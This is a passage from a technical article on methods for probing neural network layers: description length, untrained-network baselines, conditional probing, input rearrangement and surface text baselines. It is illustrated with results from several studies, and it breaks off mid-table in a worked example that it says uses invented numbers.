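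The better reference is therefore the label entropy multiplied by the number of labels, which Voita and Titov mention but don't use for their compression figures. On the unbalanced coreference data, they report a compression of 4.0 for ELMo's first contextual layer. Measured against the label entropy of about 0.75 bits, it would be about 3.0, assuming the training labels have the same balance as the test labels. The reference is the same for every layer, so changing it doesn't affect comparisons between layers on the same labels, but it can change comparisons between concepts.

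The entropy used as a baseline can also decide whether a layer appears to hold any information. In *Cosine Misleads*, one model's probe had an accuracy of 66% and a log loss of 1.307 nats. Four equally common answers would have an entropy of 1.386 nats, and subtracting the loss would leave 0.079 nats of apparent information. The actual answers were unbalanced and had an entropy of 1.267 nats, which leaves −0.040 nats. The paper uses the lower entropy for this reason.

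Repeated inputs can produce even greater compression. If 1,000 distinct inputs have random yes/no labels and appear 50 times each, a perfect lookup table needs about 1 bit to encode each input's label the first time and almost nothing after that. It therefore encodes 50,000 labels in about 1,000 bits, compressing them by a factor of 50, even though the layer represents only the identity of the inputs. Doubling the number of copies doubles this factor. Description length therefore doesn't replace a control task, and Voita and Titov were right to measure both.

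The number of examples can even change which layer has the shorter code. Suppose a probe on one layer learns quickly but levels off at a log loss of 0.3 bits per label, so that encoding n labels takes about 200 + 0.3n bits. A probe on another layer learns slowly but reaches 0.2 bits per label, for a total of 1,000 + 0.2n. The first layer has the shorter code only when there are fewer than 8,000 labels. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) object to description length for this reason in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*. They propose fixing the target loss instead of the dataset size, and measuring how hard it is to learn a predictor that reaches that loss.

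### Is description length necessary on large datasets?

Ray Choudhury and Kalra question whether researchers need description length for large datasets. Besides pointing to their results on filtered test sets, they give a theoretical argument. For a simple model with p weights and n examples, the description length is approximately

the log loss of the best-fitting model on all the data + (p/2) log₂ n.

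A probe's code length depends on the network's activations even when n, the number of labeled examples, is large. Its first term measures how well the probe fits the labels from those activations, and it grows in proportion to n. The second term, the number of bits needed to describe the model, is independent of the activations but grows much more slowly. Code lengths can therefore help to compare two networks, although some researchers have concluded that they shouldn't, because they don't depend on the dataset when n is large.

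For a linear probe on BERT's 768 activations and the 207,830 coreference training examples, the model cost is about 6,800 bits. If one network allows a log loss of 0.3 bits per label and another 0.5, their total log losses differ by about 41,600 bits. The model cost is the same for both networks, so it cancels out. Using a small neural network as the probe on this dataset, Voita and Titov measured code lengths of about 51,000 bits for ELMo's first contextual layer and 65,000 for the same layer with random weights.

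If the model term in the formula cancels, comparing description lengths is the same as comparing total log losses. For a linear probe with plenty of data, description length therefore adds little information beyond log loss. It can still add a lot beyond accuracy, which ignores how confident the probe is.

Even this narrower claim may not hold for neural networks. Ray Choudhury and Kalra acknowledge that the approximation fails for complex networks, but they treat their own probes as simple models, including one with a hidden layer of 1,024 units. The formula assigns the model the same description length for any two tasks if the probe has the same number of weights. But on ELMo's word embeddings, with the same starting probe and the same 950,028 words, the variational code kept 33 and 49 hidden units for the real tags and 214 and 137 for the random ones.

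## What do baselines on the representation show?

A researcher can also keep the real labels and change the probe's input. She might train the same probe on activations from an untrained network, on plain word vectors, or on the trained network's activations for scrambled inputs. If the probe scores almost as well on the replacement, training the network explains little of the original score. The conclusion she can draw depends on how much of the information in the original representation the replacement preserves.

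### Why random weights are hard to beat

Even in an untrained network, different inputs nearly always produce different activations. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a matrix of random, normally distributed weights, scaled so that lengths stay the same on average. With m outputs, the squared distance between two inputs typically changes by a fraction of about √(2/m), which is 6% for 500 outputs. Inputs that start far apart therefore stay far apart, and a probe with enough examples can learn which label goes with which input.

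Random weights can even make a concept easier to read. In the toy network, the label is whether a equals b, and a linear probe on those two numbers gets 0 bits. Suppose a and b first pass through ten units that each compute max(0, ua + vb), with different random values of u and v. The four possible inputs almost always map to four points that don't lie in one plane, so a flat boundary can separate them under any labelling, including this one. A linear probe on the units' outputs can therefore reach 1 bit even though the network is untrained.

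*Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* measured how much of a layer's input random weights preserve in image classifiers. It replaced the weights of one layer at a time with random ones, kept that layer's inputs the same, and fitted a linear decoder to reconstruct the inputs from the outputs. In 10 of 13 networks, the random weights preserved more of the input on average than the trained ones. The difference in R² ranged from 0.103 in favour of random weights to 0.039 in favour of trained ones. In three of those ten networks, it was below 0.01, small enough to depend on the choice of decoder.

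The same study then gave the random layers one trained property at a time. Matching how often each unit was active made the inputs harder to reconstruct in all 13 networks, while copying the directions that the trained weights pick out (their singular vectors) made them easier to reconstruct in 11. In ResNet-50, these changes had effects of −0.022 and +0.035, yet the trained and random layers differed by only 0.003. A small gap between a trained layer and a random one therefore doesn't show that training changed little.

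### The gap shrinks as the probe gets more examples

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, used an untrained LSTM with random weights between −0.1 and 0.1 as a baseline for trained ones. LSTMs are networks that read a sentence one word at a time and carry a running state. The trained LSTMs were trained on four tasks: predicting the next word, translating English into German, predicting the neighbouring sentences, and reproducing the input sentence.

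Zhang and Bowman's probes had one hidden layer and predicted the part of speech (45 tags) and the supertag (1,327 tags) of each word in newspaper text. A supertag is a detailed label for how a word combines with the words around it. They trained the probes on all the labelled sentences, on 10% of them, and on 1%, which is fewer than 500 sentences.

The table compares the first layer of the paper's largest bidirectional language model with the first layer of an untrained network. The last column shows results for a lookup table that gives each word its most common tag in the probe's training data.

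| Label | Probe training data | Language model | Untrained network | Gap | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 100% | 96.7% | 93.7% | 3.0 | 89.9% |
| Part of speech | 10% | 96.0% | 90.5% | 5.5 | 88.6% |
| Part of speech | 1% | 94.8% | 74.5% | 20.3 | 81.8% |
| Supertag | 100% | 93.0% | 85.4% | 7.6 | 71.6% |
| Supertag | 10% | 90.1% | 77.0% | 13.1 | 68.3% |
| Supertag | 1% | 83.9% | 60.9% | 23.0 | 62.3% |

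When the probe is trained on all the data, the untrained network achieves 56% of the language model's improvement over the lookup table for part of speech and 64% for supertags. With 1% of the data, it does worse than the lookup table on both tasks. Reporting only the first comparison would make the language model's training seem far less useful than reporting only the second.

Zhang and Bowman suspected that the untrained state preserves the identity of nearby words, so that a probe with many training examples can memorise which combinations of words go with which tags. To test this, they trained probes to identify a neighbouring word from the state, choosing among about 1,000 words of medium frequency. Probes on the untrained networks did better than probes on any trained network, so the trained networks' lead on tags can't be explained by better preservation of neighbouring words. The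 test is good evidence, although it left out the most common words, such as "the", which reveal a lot about their neighbours' tags. The result may not extend to other architectures, since Li, Cotterell and Sachan found that the current word was harder to identify from an untrained GPT-2 than from the trained model.

The number of examples also changed how accuracy varied across layers. These are the accuracies for part of speech, where layer 0 is the word embeddings.

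| Network and probe training data | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, 100% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 90.5% |
| Untrained, 1% | 79.1% | 74.5% | 68.7% |
| Language model, 100% | 90.6% | 96.7% | 96.9% |
| Language model, 1% | 89.7% | 94.8% | 94.3% |

With all the data, the untrained network's curve peaks in the middle, so a similar peak in a trained network doesn't by itself show that the first layer learned to process grammar. Zhang and Bowman found that the first layer beat the second on part of speech in nearly all their networks, trained or not, and they attribute this to the architecture. With 1% of the data, the untrained network's curve falls from the start because each added layer mixes in more context, and the probe has too few examples to use it.

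The amount of probe training data can even reverse the ranking of networks. With all the data, part-of-speech probes were more accurate on the first layer of the untrained network than on the first layer of any of the eight networks trained to reproduce their input. With 1% of the data, they were less accurate on the untrained network than on any of the eight. A researcher could therefore conclude that this kind of training damages information about grammar or that it helps, depending on the size of the probing dataset. Reporting the gap between trained and untrained networks at several dataset sizes, or using description length, can avoid both mistakes.

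### Which weights to randomise

"Untrained" can mean several things. In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) reset BERT in two ways. One version kept the trained word embeddings but had random weights in the layers above them, and the other was random throughout. The table shows the scores of a probe with one hidden layer.

| Task | Trained BERT | Random layers, trained embeddings | Random throughout |
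|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (accuracy) | 90.3 | 86.5 | 69.2 |
| Grammatical links between words (attachment score) | 76.7 | 54.1 | 42.8 |
| Names (F1) | 84.8 | 69.4 | 53.3 |

For part of speech, trained BERT scores 3.7 points above the baseline with trained embeddings and 21.1 above the one with random embeddings. Trained embeddings tend to place similar words close together, so a probe trained on "walk" labelled as a verb can make a good guess at "stroll". Random embeddings don't help in this way. The baseline with trained embeddings is better for measuring what the layers above the embeddings contribute, and the one with random embeddings is better for measuring what training contributes as a whole. The choice of test items also matters, as Ray Choudhury and Kalra showed with their filtered test sets.

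The gap also depends on the probe. Cao and his co-authors proposed a probe that searches for weights in BERT to set to zero so that the remaining network can perform the task with a simple output layer. For names, it scored 87.9 on trained BERT and 30.8 on the fully random version, a gap of 57 points, compared with 32 for the ordinary probe. They conclude that their probe is better at finding what the network has learned and worse at learning the task by itself. That seems right for names and grammatical links, but for part of speech it scored slightly higher than the ordinary probe on both random versions. It also changes the network's computation, so its score measures what BERT could do with some weights removed, not what one layer holds.

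### Comparing a layer with the word alone

A baseline can also be a simpler function of the same input. The embeddings and the lookup table above are examples, since both depend only on the word and ignore its context. Pimentel and colleagues formalised this idea with control functions. A control function c takes the activations R for a word in its sentence and returns something that may contain less information. Theirs recover the word from the activations and return a fixed vector for it. If T is the label, the layer's gain over the control function is

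G = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R).

Because c(R) is computed from R, the data processing inequality implies that the gain can't be negative. The gain also equals the conditional mutual information I(T; R | c(R)), which is the information about T that the layer adds when the word is already known.

To estimate the gain, Pimentel and colleagues trained one probe on each representation and subtracted the log losses. Each loss is too high by that probe's own error, so

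estimated gain = true gain + error of the baseline probe − error of the layer's probe.

Apart from sampling noise, a single layer's apparent information can only be too low, but the difference between two such estimates can be too high or too low. On part of speech, BERT's estimated gain over fastText was positive in only five of eleven languages. The next table adds a second baseline, which learns a separate vector for each word from the probe's training data. All figures are in bits.

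| Language | Log loss, BERT | Log loss, fastText | Log loss, one vector per word | Gain over fastText | Gain over one vector per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| Turkish | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.88 | −0.13 | 0.52 |
| Tamil | 0.58 | 0.47 | 1.57 | −0.11 | 0.99 |

The baseline that uses the word's identity is much easier to beat than the one that uses its fastText vector, even though, in theory, the identity contains at least as much information about the tag. FastText builds vectors partly from pieces of a word's spelling, which probably lets the probe use the endings of Turkish and Tamil words that it never saw in training. BERT's gain in Turkish is therefore negative when measured against the fastText baseline but more than half a bit when measured against the identity baseline.

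When Pimentel and colleagues also probed for the type of grammatical link between two words, BERT's gain over fastText was positive in every language and largest in English, at 0.55 bits. They describe this as at most 12% more information than the baseline. That percentage is a share of the label's total entropy, most of which the words alone already account for. In English, fastText leaves 1.00 bits of uncertainty about the link and BERT leaves 0.45. BERT therefore removes more than half of the uncertainty that remains after fastText, which is a substantial contribution from context even though 12% looks minor.

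### No more information than the sentence

Pimentel and colleagues point out that if every sentence produces different activations, BERT's activations hold exactly as much information about the label as the sentence S does, because one could in principle recover the sentence from the activations. They consider this assumption mild. There are only countably many sentences but a continuum of possible activations, so two sentences are vanishingly unlikely to produce exactly the same activations if one ignores rounding.

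The argument also applies to the activations for a single word, provided they differ for every sentence and position. With perfect probes, the gain over the word W would be

I(T; S) − I(T; W) = I(T; S | W).

This formula measures how much the rest of a sentence reveals about a word's label, which is a property of the language and does not depend on any network.

The argument also applies to an untrained BERT, as long as its random weights keep different sentences distinct. With perfect probes and unlimited data, the trained and untrained networks would score the same, and the shrinking gap in Zhang and Bowman's experiment is consistent with this. A gap between the two networks is therefore evidence about how easily a particular probe can learn the labels from a particular number of examples, but it can't show that the untrained network lacks the information.

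Pimentel and colleagues conclude from this that the field needs a measure of how easily information can be extracted. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, conclude instead that mutual information is the wrong quantity to estimate. They use Xu, Zhao and colleagues' definition of usable information, which depends on a chosen family of probes, and extend it to cases where the probe already has access to a baseline.

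### Giving the probe the baseline and the layer together

Subtracting the baseline's score from the layer's can mislead when the layer and the baseline hold different parts of the answer. In the earlier example, word identity provided 2.9 of the 3 bits of tag entropy, because only a tenth of the tokens belonged to ambiguous words. Suppose that each ambiguous word can be a noun or a verb, and that a layer has discarded word identity and holds a single number: +1 for an ambiguous word used as a noun, −1 for one used as a verb, and 0 for any other word.

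That number is 0 for 90% of the tokens, so its entropy is below 0.6 bits, and the layer can't provide more information about the tag than that. The layer resolves every case that the word leaves open, but subtracting the baseline's 2.9 bits gives −2.3 bits at best, which makes the layer look useless. A probe that has both the word and the layer gains 0.1 bits over the word alone, the most possible.

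Conditional probing measures this second quantity. With B for the baseline and R for the layer, the two calculations are

separate probes: score(R) − score(B)

conditional probing: score(B and R together) − score(B).

If the score is the negative of the log loss, conditional probing estimates

I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, R),

where Y is the label, V is the family of allowed probes, and H_V is the lowest expected log loss that any probe in the family can reach. To give a probe both representations, Hewitt and colleagues join the two lists of numbers into one. For the baseline probe, they replace the layer's half with zeros.

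They applied this to ELMo with linear probes, using its word embeddings as the baseline. The table shows the results in bits.

| Label | Layer 1, separate probes | Layer 2, separate probes | Layer 1, conditional | Layer 2, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Type of grammatical link | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Names | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
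| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

When each probe is given only its own layer, the first layer leads the second by 0.04 bits on part of speech. When both probes are also given the embeddings, the lead falls to 0.02 bits. About half of that lead therefore came from information that was already in the embeddings and that the second layer had made harder to read. This supports Hewitt and Liang's suggestion that the first layer scored well partly because words are easier to identify from it.

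In RoBERTa, which has 12 layers above its embeddings, separate probes show part-of-speech information declining in the later layers. Conditional probing shows that the part-of-speech information missing from the embeddings stays readable much deeper into the network. Switching to conditional probing also shrinks the differences between layers for grammatical links, but it changes the results for names and sentiment very little.

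The sentiment row also gives a rough check on the estimates. A probe with both representations can ignore the baseline, so with perfectly fitted probes and unlimited test data, the conditional figure could never be below the separate one. But for layer 1, the conditional figure is 0.17 bits and the separate one is 0.18. Sentiment has only one label per sentence, so it offers less data than the other tasks, but differences of 0.01 bits in this table are still weak evidence.

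Conditional probing can also miss information that the probe would have to combine non-linearly with the baseline. In the toy network, for example, a linear probe with *a* as its baseline would gain nothing from a layer that held *b*.

The method also roughly doubles the number of activations, so the probe can fit arbitrary labels on about twice as many examples. In a small dataset, this could make the layer's contribution look too small or even negative. The zeros keep the two inputs the same length but give the baseline probe nothing extra to overfit. Replacing them with the layer's activations for randomly chosen other examples would make the comparison fairer.

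Instead of a word embedding, B in the formula could be the activations of an untrained network or a surface baseline such as input length.

### Moving every cell of a Hex board

A researcher can also keep the trained network and disrupt its inputs in a way that matters to the network but not to the probe. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) does this for a network trained by the AlphaZero method to play Hex. In Hex, two players take turns filling the hexagonal cells of a board, here nine by nine, and each tries to build a chain between their own two sides.

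They probed for nine patterns that players learn. One is the bridge, where two pieces share two empty neighbouring cells. If the opponent fills one cell, the player can connect the pieces through the other. For each pattern, they generated 2,500 boards and used about 500 for testing. Positive boards contained the pattern and some random enemy pieces. Negative boards had matching statistics but placed the pattern's pieces at random, so a probe couldn't succeed by counting pieces.

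For the control, Lovering and colleagues applied one random rearrangement of the 81 cells to every board. They ran the rearranged boards through the trained network and trained new probes to predict the original labels. They call the resulting difference in accuracy selectivity, although their control changes the inputs rather than the labels, which Hewitt and Liang's control task changed.

The rearrangement maps boards one-to-one and keeps each board's label. Class balance, label entropy, input entropy and the number of pieces stay the same. So does linear separability in the raw input, because a linear probe on the board has one weight per cell, and rearranging the weights in the same way gives the same predictions. Any consistent difference in a later layer must come from how the network processes the arrangement of the pieces.

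This control is closely related to an untrained network. The first layer multiplies the whole board by a matrix of weights, so rearranging the boards is equivalent to rearranging the columns of that matrix. The trained weights keep their values, but those in the first layer now apply to the wrong cells. If all the weights were random, the rearrangement would make no difference on average. The equivalence doesn't hold for a convolutional network, which applies the same weights to each small neighbourhood of the board, so that even random weights treat neighbouring cells differently from distant ones.

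Compressibility is the one property of the dataset that may seem to change. On an ordinary board, the pieces of a pattern lie close together, which helps a compressor that reads cells in spatial order. The rearrangement scatters them, so the compressed file may be larger. But the shortest possible description of the dataset only has to add the rearrangement itself, which takes log₂(81!), or about 401 bits. That is less than a fifth of a bit per board. A rise in the gzip size would therefore reflect the limits of gzip more than any real increase in the variety of the boards.

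The probes did clearly better on the real boards for most patterns. The exceptions were two patterns called ladders, where the probes also did well on the rearranged boards. Lovering and colleagues suggest that this is because ladders lie along the edges of the board and so have fewer possible configurations. A probe could recognise them from which cells are full. This dataset therefore can't provide much evidence that the network has the concept of a ladder, but the small difference doesn't show that the network lacks it.

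A large difference shows that the network's processing fits the real geometry of the board, but not necessarily that it represents a particular pattern. Lovering and colleagues found that the first layer had learned almost perfectly which cells are neighbours, and this information could help a probe with any of the patterns. The rearranged boards are also unlike anything in the network's training, which may make its activations less informative in general.

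Lovering and colleagues also compared layers. Patterns that could win the game at once were easiest to detect in the last layers, and the same patterns with only long-term value in the middle layers. This comparison used the probes' accuracy on the real boards without subtracting the control. To create the short-term versions, the researchers connected the pattern to the edges of the board, which changed the probing dataset as well as the pattern's importance. A probe on the last layers might therefore partly be detecting an almost finished chain. Lovering and colleagues suggest instead that short-term patterns require information from the whole board, or that they matter most for choosing the next move. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

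### What each baseline leaves open

All of these baselines keep the real labels, so they also keep any accidental link between the labels and the inputs. In the story about tanks, a trained network might beat an untrained one because it has learned to represent clouds. The table lists each baseline's more specific limits.

| Baseline | Holds fixed | Changes | Cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with random weights throughout | Inputs, labels, architecture, type of probe | All the weights | That the lead comes from better word embeddings, or would shrink with more probe training data |
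| Random layers on trained embeddings | The above, plus the trained embeddings | The weights above the embeddings | That an earlier layer did the work and the probed layer only passed it on |
| Word vectors, with separate probes | Inputs and labels | Removes the context | That the layer adds something the word vectors lack, even if the difference is zero or negative |
| Conditional probing | The baseline's information, which both probes receive | Adds the layer's activations | That the layer holds more, in a form the probe can't combine with the baseline |
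| One fixed rearrangement of the input | Labels, class balance, input entropy, linear separability of the raw input | Which parts of the input the network treats as neighbours | That the network knows the general layout but not the concept, or does worse only because the inputs are unfamiliar |

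## How can a study vary the dataset to test a claim about a layer?

Controls on the labels or the representation mostly don't change the examples, so they can't rule out a misleading cue like the clouds in the tank photographs. To rule one out, a researcher has to change the examples or how she uses them. She can compare positives with negatives that resemble them, keep related examples on the same side of the train-test split, or check how well a classifier does with the text alone.

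### Comparing similar examples

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) studied a language model, Qwen3-8B, that reads a group conversation and decides whether to speak or stay silent. The model can write out its reasoning first. To find out whether it has already decided before it starts writing, they trained linear probes to predict the decision from activations just before and just after the reasoning.

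A probe could have scored well on Mendi and Bent's data just by telling two kinds of conversation apart, because the examples that called for speaking came from specially constructed scenarios, while many of the others came from ordinary background dialogue. They therefore repeated the analysis within single families of scenario, such as those where someone gets a fact wrong, so that the examples were much more alike in wording and task. They also trained a text baseline on TF-IDF features, which are word counts weighted toward rare words. The table shows AUROC.

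| Model and position | Layer probe | Text baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model, before its reasoning | 0.664 | 0.631 |
| Reasoning model, after its reasoning | 0.976 | 0.631 |
| Model trained to decide without reasoning | 0.997 | 0.621 |

Before the reasoning, the probe barely beats the text baseline (first row). A weak probe is unlikely to be the reason, because the same kind of probe at the same position predicts the other model's decision almost perfectly (last row).

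The experiment can't rule out a small early signal, though. With 196 examples, an AUROC near 0.65 has a standard error of at least about 0.04, which is more than the difference between the probe and the baseline. The result also depends on the format of the examples. Most were three-line contexts. When Mendi and Bent used complete conversations, they found a modest signal beyond the text baseline. A probe trained on the short contexts was close to chance on the complete conversations.

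The score after the reasoning is harder to interpret because the activations then follow a written argument that may state the decision, while the text baseline uses only the original conversation. The probe's AUROC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 for the first three quarters of the reasoning and rose only at the end. The model may decide late, or the probe may pick up the conclusion from the text the model has just written. A text baseline that included the reasoning would be a fairer comparison.

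Matching works for single words too. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied a language model's readout, the final matrix of weights, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary and turns activations into a score for each token. They trained probes on the rows, rather than on activations, to recognise 35 categories of meaning, such as nouns for animals. In Pythia-160M, the probes' median balanced accuracy rose from 0.499 before the model was trained to 0.874 at the end of its training.

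Animal names may also be rarer or longer than other tokens, so a probe could recognise them by those properties. He and colleagues used two controls. In the first, they trained probes to recognise random sets of tokens that matched each category on properties such as frequency, length and the size of the row. In the second, they shuffled the labels among tokens with similar properties. After 512 training steps, 33 of the 35 categories beat the 95th percentile of both controls. By chance, about two would beat the 95th percentile of either control.

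Frequency and length therefore can't explain the scores. But the tokens in a random set share no meaning, so a real category could score higher because of any trait its words have in common. The probe for animals might have learned to recognise concrete nouns, or words that appear in texts about nature. To test for animals specifically, a researcher could use negatives that are plant names with the same frequency and length as the animal names, much as Mendi and Bent compared examples within a family.

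He and colleagues also kept variants of a word, such as "dog" and "Dog", on the same side of the split. The early rise stayed the same, but the final median fell from 0.874 to 0.841, so near copies across the split had added about 0.03 to the final score.

### Keeping related examples together

In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) used this kind of split as their main defence against leakage. They wrote 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps and made 1,400 versions of them, some with a wrong intermediate answer inserted into the context. Linear probes on five model variants detected the wrong answers with an AUROC above 0.98.

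Every problem has a correct and a corrupted version, so with a random split the probe could train on one version and be tested on the other. When Goel and colleagues held out whole problems instead, the AUROC changed by at most 0.003, so the probe doesn't depend on having seen the problem before. A large drop wasn't very likely anyway, because recognising a problem doesn't reveal which version it is.

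Their other split, by type of wrong answer, is a harder test. The five types were off by one, wrong operation, wrong unit, ten times too large, and a percentage taken from the wrong base. They trained the probe on four types and tested it on the fifth. The AUROC stayed above 0.91 for every held-out type and every model, so the probe hadn't just learned a separate sign for each type of error.

The probe may still have learned signs that several types share. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that digits, units, size and length remain correlated with the label. They conclude that the signal comes from the model's computation rather than from the identity of the tokens, because the AUROC in the embedding layer was exactly 0.5 at the last token. But it would also be 0.5 if every prompt ended with the same token, since that token's embedding would be identical in every example. Most of the rise in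 AUROC came in the next layer, where the last position can first receive information from earlier tokens, including the wrong number. The average embedding of all the tokens would be a better surface baseline because it includes that number. It would be better still to make each number right in some problems and wrong in equally many others, so that the number alone would not predict the label.

A split can hold out more than one problem at a time. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* used 11 story templates to study how models assign responsibility and blame. It sorted the stories into eight types, trained probes on seven to predict properties such as whether a character acted intentionally, and tested them on the eighth. A probe that relied on the events of one type of story would do badly, but one that relied on phrases found in all eight could still do well.

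### What the words alone can predict

A text baseline can show how well such phrases alone predict the label. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing*, Raimondi and Gabbrielli (2026) probed four language models for Bloom's taxonomy, which sorts exam questions into six levels of thinking: remember, understand, apply, analyse, evaluate and create. They had 188 questions at each level, 1,128 in total, so random guessing would be right 17% of the time.

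| Input to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| TF-IDF word features | 73% |
| Sentence embeddings | 62% |
| Activations from the better layers | about 90% |

Word counts alone predict the labels fairly well, which isn't surprising, since "define" and "list" suggest remembering while "design" suggests creating. The layer probes score 17 points higher, which is far too large a gap to be noise on a dataset of this size, so a linear probe can read the labels more easily from the activations than from word counts.

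The remaining 17 points may not come from a representation of cognitive difficulty. Word counts ignore word order, so a classifier that uses them can't easily distinguish an instruction from a question that contains the same verb. It also has to learn from the training questions that "list" and "name" are similar, which a language model has already learned. Both advantages would help a layer probe recognise how a question is phrased. The probes' errors hint that they use phrasing. They mostly confused neighbouring levels, but they also mixed up "apply" and "create", and Raimondi and Gabbrielli suggest this is because both kinds of question often give instructions.

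A probe could also use the source of a question as a cue. The dataset combines students' queries from computer science courses with multiple-choice items from an educational collection. In the extreme case, if three of the six levels came only from one source and three only from the other, a probe that detected only the source could guess the level correctly one time in three instead of one in six. Raimondi and Gabbrielli value this variety because it stops the probes from relying on one template, but they report no control for source. A researcher could repeat the experiment within each source, and then train on one and test on the other.

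The text baseline in *Examining Social Attribution* is limited in a different way because it had only the story. The layer probes read activations at the verdict, after the models had reasoned step by step. The probes beat the baseline in most layers of three of the five models, but as in *Why2Speak*, some of that lead may come from the reasoning text.

### When the text does as well as the layer

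Even if the text baseline had matched the layer probes, the scores wouldn't have shown that the layer holds only surface features.

Suppose a probe detects questions at the "create" level, and the dataset has equal numbers of questions that are and aren't at that level. The word "design" is the surface cue, and it gives the right answer for 90 out of 100 questions. One layer holds only the cue. Another layer holds the concept but not the cue, and noise limits a probe on that layer to 90% accuracy, whether or not the cue is right. The table shows how many questions each classifier gets right.

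| Classifier | 90 questions where the cue is right | 10 questions where the cue is wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text baseline | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Probe on the layer with the cue | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Probe on the layer with the concept | 81 | 9 | 90 |

All three have the same accuracy, although the last layer represents the concept the researcher was looking for. They tie because the cue and the concept agree so often in this dataset. If they always agreed, the baseline would be perfect and no layer could do better.

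Conditional probing, which gives the probe both the cue and the layer, can help here, but only if the researcher uses a measure other than accuracy, such as log loss. With the cue alone, the best log loss is 0.47 bits. If the errors of the cue and the layer are independent, adding the second layer lowers it to 0.26 bits. Accuracy stays at 90%, because the probe can only guess when the two disagree. A researcher who compared only accuracies would again think that the layer had contributed nothing.

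A researcher can test whether a probe uses a concept or a cue that usually goes with it by adding questions where the cue gives the wrong answer. If she collects 50 questions where "design" gives the right answer and 50 where it gives the wrong one, a classifier that relies on the cue falls to 50%, while a probe that uses the concept still gets 90%. She should also train her probe on a dataset like this, because if the layer holds both the concept and the cue, a probe trained on the original questions may learn to use the cue.

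### Subtracting a surface baseline

Researchers often subtract the baseline's score from the layer's score and treat the difference as evidence that the layer represents the concept. Braun (2026) tested this practice in *Excess Separability*, using simulations where the right answer was known.

The application was detecting contamination, which occurs when a language model has already seen a benchmark's questions during training. A probe is trained to distinguish suspect questions from reference questions that the model can't have seen. If it succeeds, the reason could be that the model represents familiar text differently, or that the two sets differ in topic, date or style. Braun therefore proposed comparing the probe with a strong surface classifier, whose inputs are the average token embedding, short character sequences, simple statistics such as length and the share of digits, and the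 probabilities that an unrelated language model assigns to the text.

In the simulations, the two sets differed only on the surface, so a valid test at the usual 5% level should have given a false positive about 5% of the time. Braun varied the number of features in the surface classifier and tested the largest margin by which any layer beat it.

| Number of surface features | Accuracy of the surface classifier | False alarms |
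|---|---|---|
| 96 | 65.2% | 3% |
| 400 | 60.9% | 53% |
| 1,200 | 57.0% | 98.8% |

The surface difference between the sets was equally large in each case. But a classifier with more features needs more examples to learn which ones matter, so its accuracy fell and the layer's lead grew. Adding surface features made false alarms almost certain here, even though a longer list looks like a stricter control. The same problem could affect the TF-IDF baseline for Bloom's taxonomy, which had to learn the meaning of many different words from fewer than a thousand training questions.

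Braun's solution is to compare layers with each other. Each layer gets a weight, and the weights add up to zero. In the simplest case, the last layer has a weight of +1 and the first a weight of −1. If b is the baseline's accuracy, then

(last layer − b) − (first layer − b) = last layer − first layer,

so the baseline cancels. This changes the question from whether the layers separate the sets to whether they separate them better as depth increases.

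A surface difference can also become easier to read in deeper layers. In one simulation where this happened, the new test raised false alarms 72% of the time. In another, noise built up across the layers, and the probe's accuracy fell from 75.4% to 65.7% without any memorisation. The test then had almost no chance of detecting real memorisation, because a small rise in accuracy from memorisation couldn't offset the fall.

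To correct for this, Braun measures the curve that a surface difference produces by itself. Braun splits unseen reference questions into two groups that differ about as much on the surface as the suspect and reference sets do, trains probes to separate these groups at every layer, and subtracts the resulting "placebo" curve from the original one. In the simulation where the false alarm rate was 72%, this lowered it to 5%. The placebo groups must be as large as the sets in the main comparison. In one simulation, halving their size raised the false alarm rate from 7% to 22%.

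The correction worked less well on real models. The placebo curve is an estimate, and it changed a good deal when Braun split the reference questions differently. This variation had a standard deviation 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the random variation the test already allowed for. If the two sources of variation are independent, a ratio of 1.3 makes the total standard deviation √(1 + 1.3²), or 1.64 times as large as the test assumed. Including this variation raised the p-value of the study's one significant result from 0.0075 to 0.0745. Any baseline that a researcher subtracts, including an untrained network, adds its own uncertainty.

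### Changing three properties together

None of these six studies was designed to vary class balance, repetition and difficulty together. Doing so is worthwhile because their effects don't simply add up.

1. Fix the network, the layer, the position of the activations, the kind of probe and the rule for setting its penalty. If the layer is chosen by its score, choose it on separate examples.
2. From one pool of labelled examples, build eight versions of the probing dataset, one for every combination of three choices: natural or equal classes, test words that partly repeat the training words or are all new, and easy or hard examples.
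3. Use the same number of training and test examples in every version.
4. Train and test a probe on each version, using the trained network and several untrained ones.
5. Report the gap between the trained and untrained networks in each version, together with its uncertainty.

In the second step, the researcher should divide the vocabulary at random before sampling sentences, so that the new words are about as common as the repeated ones. To equalise the classes, she should resample at random within each class. She should judge difficulty by something outside the network, such as human ratings. If she used the probe's own confidence to pick hard examples, the choice would depend partly on the layer being tested.

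### An example with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. A researcher probes one layer in a trained network and an untrained one for whether a word is being used as a verb, as 20% of the words in her data are. In the natural version of the dataset, half of the test words also appear in the training set. Both probes can use lookup equally well on those words, and each is right 96% of the time. On new words, the two classes form bell curves separated by 2 in the trained network and 0.77 in the untrained one. The bell-curve model then gives the following accuracies.

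| Classes | Repeated test words | Trained network | Untrained network | Gap | Gap on harder examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
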